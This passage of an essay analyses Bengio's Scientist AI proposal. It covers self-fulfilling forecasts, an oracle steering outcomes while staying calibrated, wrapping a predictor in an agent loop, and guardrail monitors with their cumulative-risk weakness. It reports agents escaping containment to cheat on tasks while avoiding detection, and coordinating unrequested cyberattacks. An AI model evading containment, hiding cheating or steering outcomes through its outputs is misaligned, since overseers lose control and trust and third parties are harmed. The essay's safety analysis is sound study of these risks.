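For the bank, the program finds 5% and 95%. People have written a rule in advance for how it must choose among several such numbers, and others can inspect that rule. For example, if the rule is to pick the announcement with the lowest predicted harm, the program announces 5%.

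This is an improvement because people now choose openly between a calm month and a bank run, and others can object to their choice. Before, the choice depended on an accident of training inside a neural network.

However, the oracle as a whole is then choosing what to announce partly for its effects. That seems harmless when the bank is sound. If the bank is insolvent and loses more of its customers' money every week, an announcement that keeps everyone calm may lead to larger losses later. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whose losses count and over what period, which can't be determined from forecasts alone, however accurate. Bengio and colleagues say that people must define harm, but they call this a very difficult question and leave it open.

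Sometimes any forecast the program announces will make itself wrong. Suppose a figure above 50% leads the government to rescue the bank, which cuts the risk to 10%, while a lower figure leads to no rescue and a risk of 80%. The 2026 paper suggests that the program could then announce the figure with the smallest error. A figure just under 50% would be off by about 30 points and one just over 50% by about 40, so the program would choose the lower one. The government would not rescue the bank, leaving it with an 80% risk. A rule that put safety first would announce a figure above 50%, which would prompt a rescue but greatly overstate the risk.

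The oracle could instead publish both conditional forecasts, 10% with a rescue and 80% without. Publishing both would be more honest than publishing either alone, and would suit a government deciding what to do. It works less well for the original bank, because telling customers that a panic would probably make the bank fail might cause one.

All of this requires the predictor to know how people will react to its announcements. It would have little data on this, because no such oracle has existed. Bengio and his co-authors suggest adding small artificial cases of performative prediction to the training data. It is unclear how much training on these would help it predict a bank run, and AI systems have done worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones.

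Another difficulty is that small choices can add up. Bengio and colleagues imagine a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the probability the system announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. The system could guide the counter to a chosen spot by announcing 75% whenever the counter was to the left of the spot and 25% whenever it was to the right, and every forecast would be accurate.

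To rule this out, they define a kind of neutrality that requires a predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike. A neutral predictor couldn't favour a spot ten steps to the right over one ten steps to the left. It could still steer the counter to the middle, which is its own mirror image, so neutrality prevents only some kinds of steering.

An outsider would struggle to detect any of this from the oracle's record. The oracle is perfectly calibrated if it announces a 5% chance of failure for many such banks and 5% of them fail, but also if it announces 95% and 95% fail. Calibration is the usual evidence for trusting a forecaster, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts caused the bank failures.

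### Belief gives an oracle its influence

The bank's problem arises only because customers believe the oracle. Suppose that after an alarming forecast, the risk of failure is 5% plus 90% times the share of customers who believe it. If a fifth of them believe it, the risk rises to 23%, so any forecast above 50% is wrong. The only forecast that comes true is 5%, so requiring accuracy is enough to select it.

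Once more than half of the customers believe the oracle, a second forecast can also come true. If 60% believe it, a forecast of 59% is self-fulfilling, and if they all do, so is a forecast of 95%. An oracle that few people trust can therefore make forecasts about the bank without much affecting it. As more people trust it, it also has to account for the effects of its own forecasts.

This is a problem for anyone who wants an oracle with godlike authority. An oracle that everybody believed would have the most influence over events, so it would most often face cases where accuracy alone didn't settle what it should announce. Even Delphi's reply to Croesus seems to have helped start the war he had asked about. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that people would readily give an AI such influence.

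The same effect can occur in scientific research, even when the AI gives no numbers. If an AI tells thousands of scientists that a line of research looks hopeless, they may abandon it, and nobody will then find the result that would have proved the AI wrong. A good system could reduce the harm by explaining its reasons, so that some scientists can disagree.

### Most leading systems are agents

The word "oracle" gives a poor idea of what the leading AI systems of 2026 can do and what could go wrong with them, because they mostly work as agents. They write and run programs, search the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same models also answer ordinary questions, and someone who asks one about a historical date is using it much like an oracle.

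A person can doubt, check or ignore an oracle's answer before acting on it, but an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone reviews them. Trusting either system requires evidence that its answers are true, and trusting an agent also requires evidence about what it will do when a task is difficult or a rule obstructs it.

Bengio's September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. Some agents coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Breaking out of a secure system takes considerable knowledge, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem, and a high score on a knowledge test would not have been a reason to trust these agents.

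### Turning an answerer into an agent

A good question-answering system is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can query it for the action that would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, add the result to the next query and repeat. This works even if the system retains nothing between questions, because the program stores the earlier results. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe this loop and warn that someone could create it by accident or on purpose.

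Bengio and his co-authors reply that the goal would at least be visible, because it is written in the program, where people can read and change it. An agent trained in the usual way may have goals that nobody can find. Scientist AI could also check each proposed action and block the dangerous ones. This is a good reply if the user is careful, but someone who has a copy of the system and wants an agent without limits can leave out the check. Bengio and his co-authors say that stopping such people will also take security, laws and international treaties.

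Checking actions one at a time has a weakness too, because small risks accumulate. Suppose the guardrail allows any action that raises the chance of a disaster by about 10% of its current value. If that chance starts at 1 in 10,000, 50 such actions would bring it above 1%. The 2026 paper notes this problem and suggests limiting the total risk the system can take, but leaves the details to later work.

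The paper's safety argument also covers only the predictor. The paper says a system built around Scientist AI may be an agent even if the predictor isn't, and it offers no guarantee for such a system. LawZero says it is now researching agents of this kind. If they become its main product, the case for safety will depend on arguments LawZero hasn't yet made.

### Commercial pressure

A safer design that does less could easily lose to agents, because companies want AI that does the work, and customers will pay more for a finished program than for advice on how to write it. The 2025 paper cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and it acknowledges that competition between companies and between countries favours agents. LawZero started with $40 million, while Anthropic alone is worth about $1 trillion.

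Bengio and his co-authors reply in part that AI can provide much of its value without agents. Scientist AI could propose the experiment that would best distinguish between rival theories, and people would decide whether to run it. This seems right for some research, though it still requires human decisions in a process that companies are trying to speed up. The researchers also hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits for agents if a safer system can provide many of the same benefits.

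Their most practical reply is the guardrail, because companies can use one without giving up their agents. A company that fears lawsuits or accidents might well pay for it. But each check takes time and money, and each false alarm stops useful work, so a company under pressure could set the guardrail to allow more risk. Bengio and colleagues also say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, so LawZero would have to keep up with the richest companies in the industry.

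They describe a quicker route, which is to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail while work on the full system continues. That would narrow the gap in ability, but such a model has already learned to imitate people, which Scientist AI is supposed to avoid.

A guardrail would also differ from the oracles people usually imagine because one program would send it questions, thousands of times a day, and another would act on each answer immediately. Nobody would review each answer first, so people would have to test the guardrail thoroughly before switching it on and keep checking samples of its decisions afterwards.
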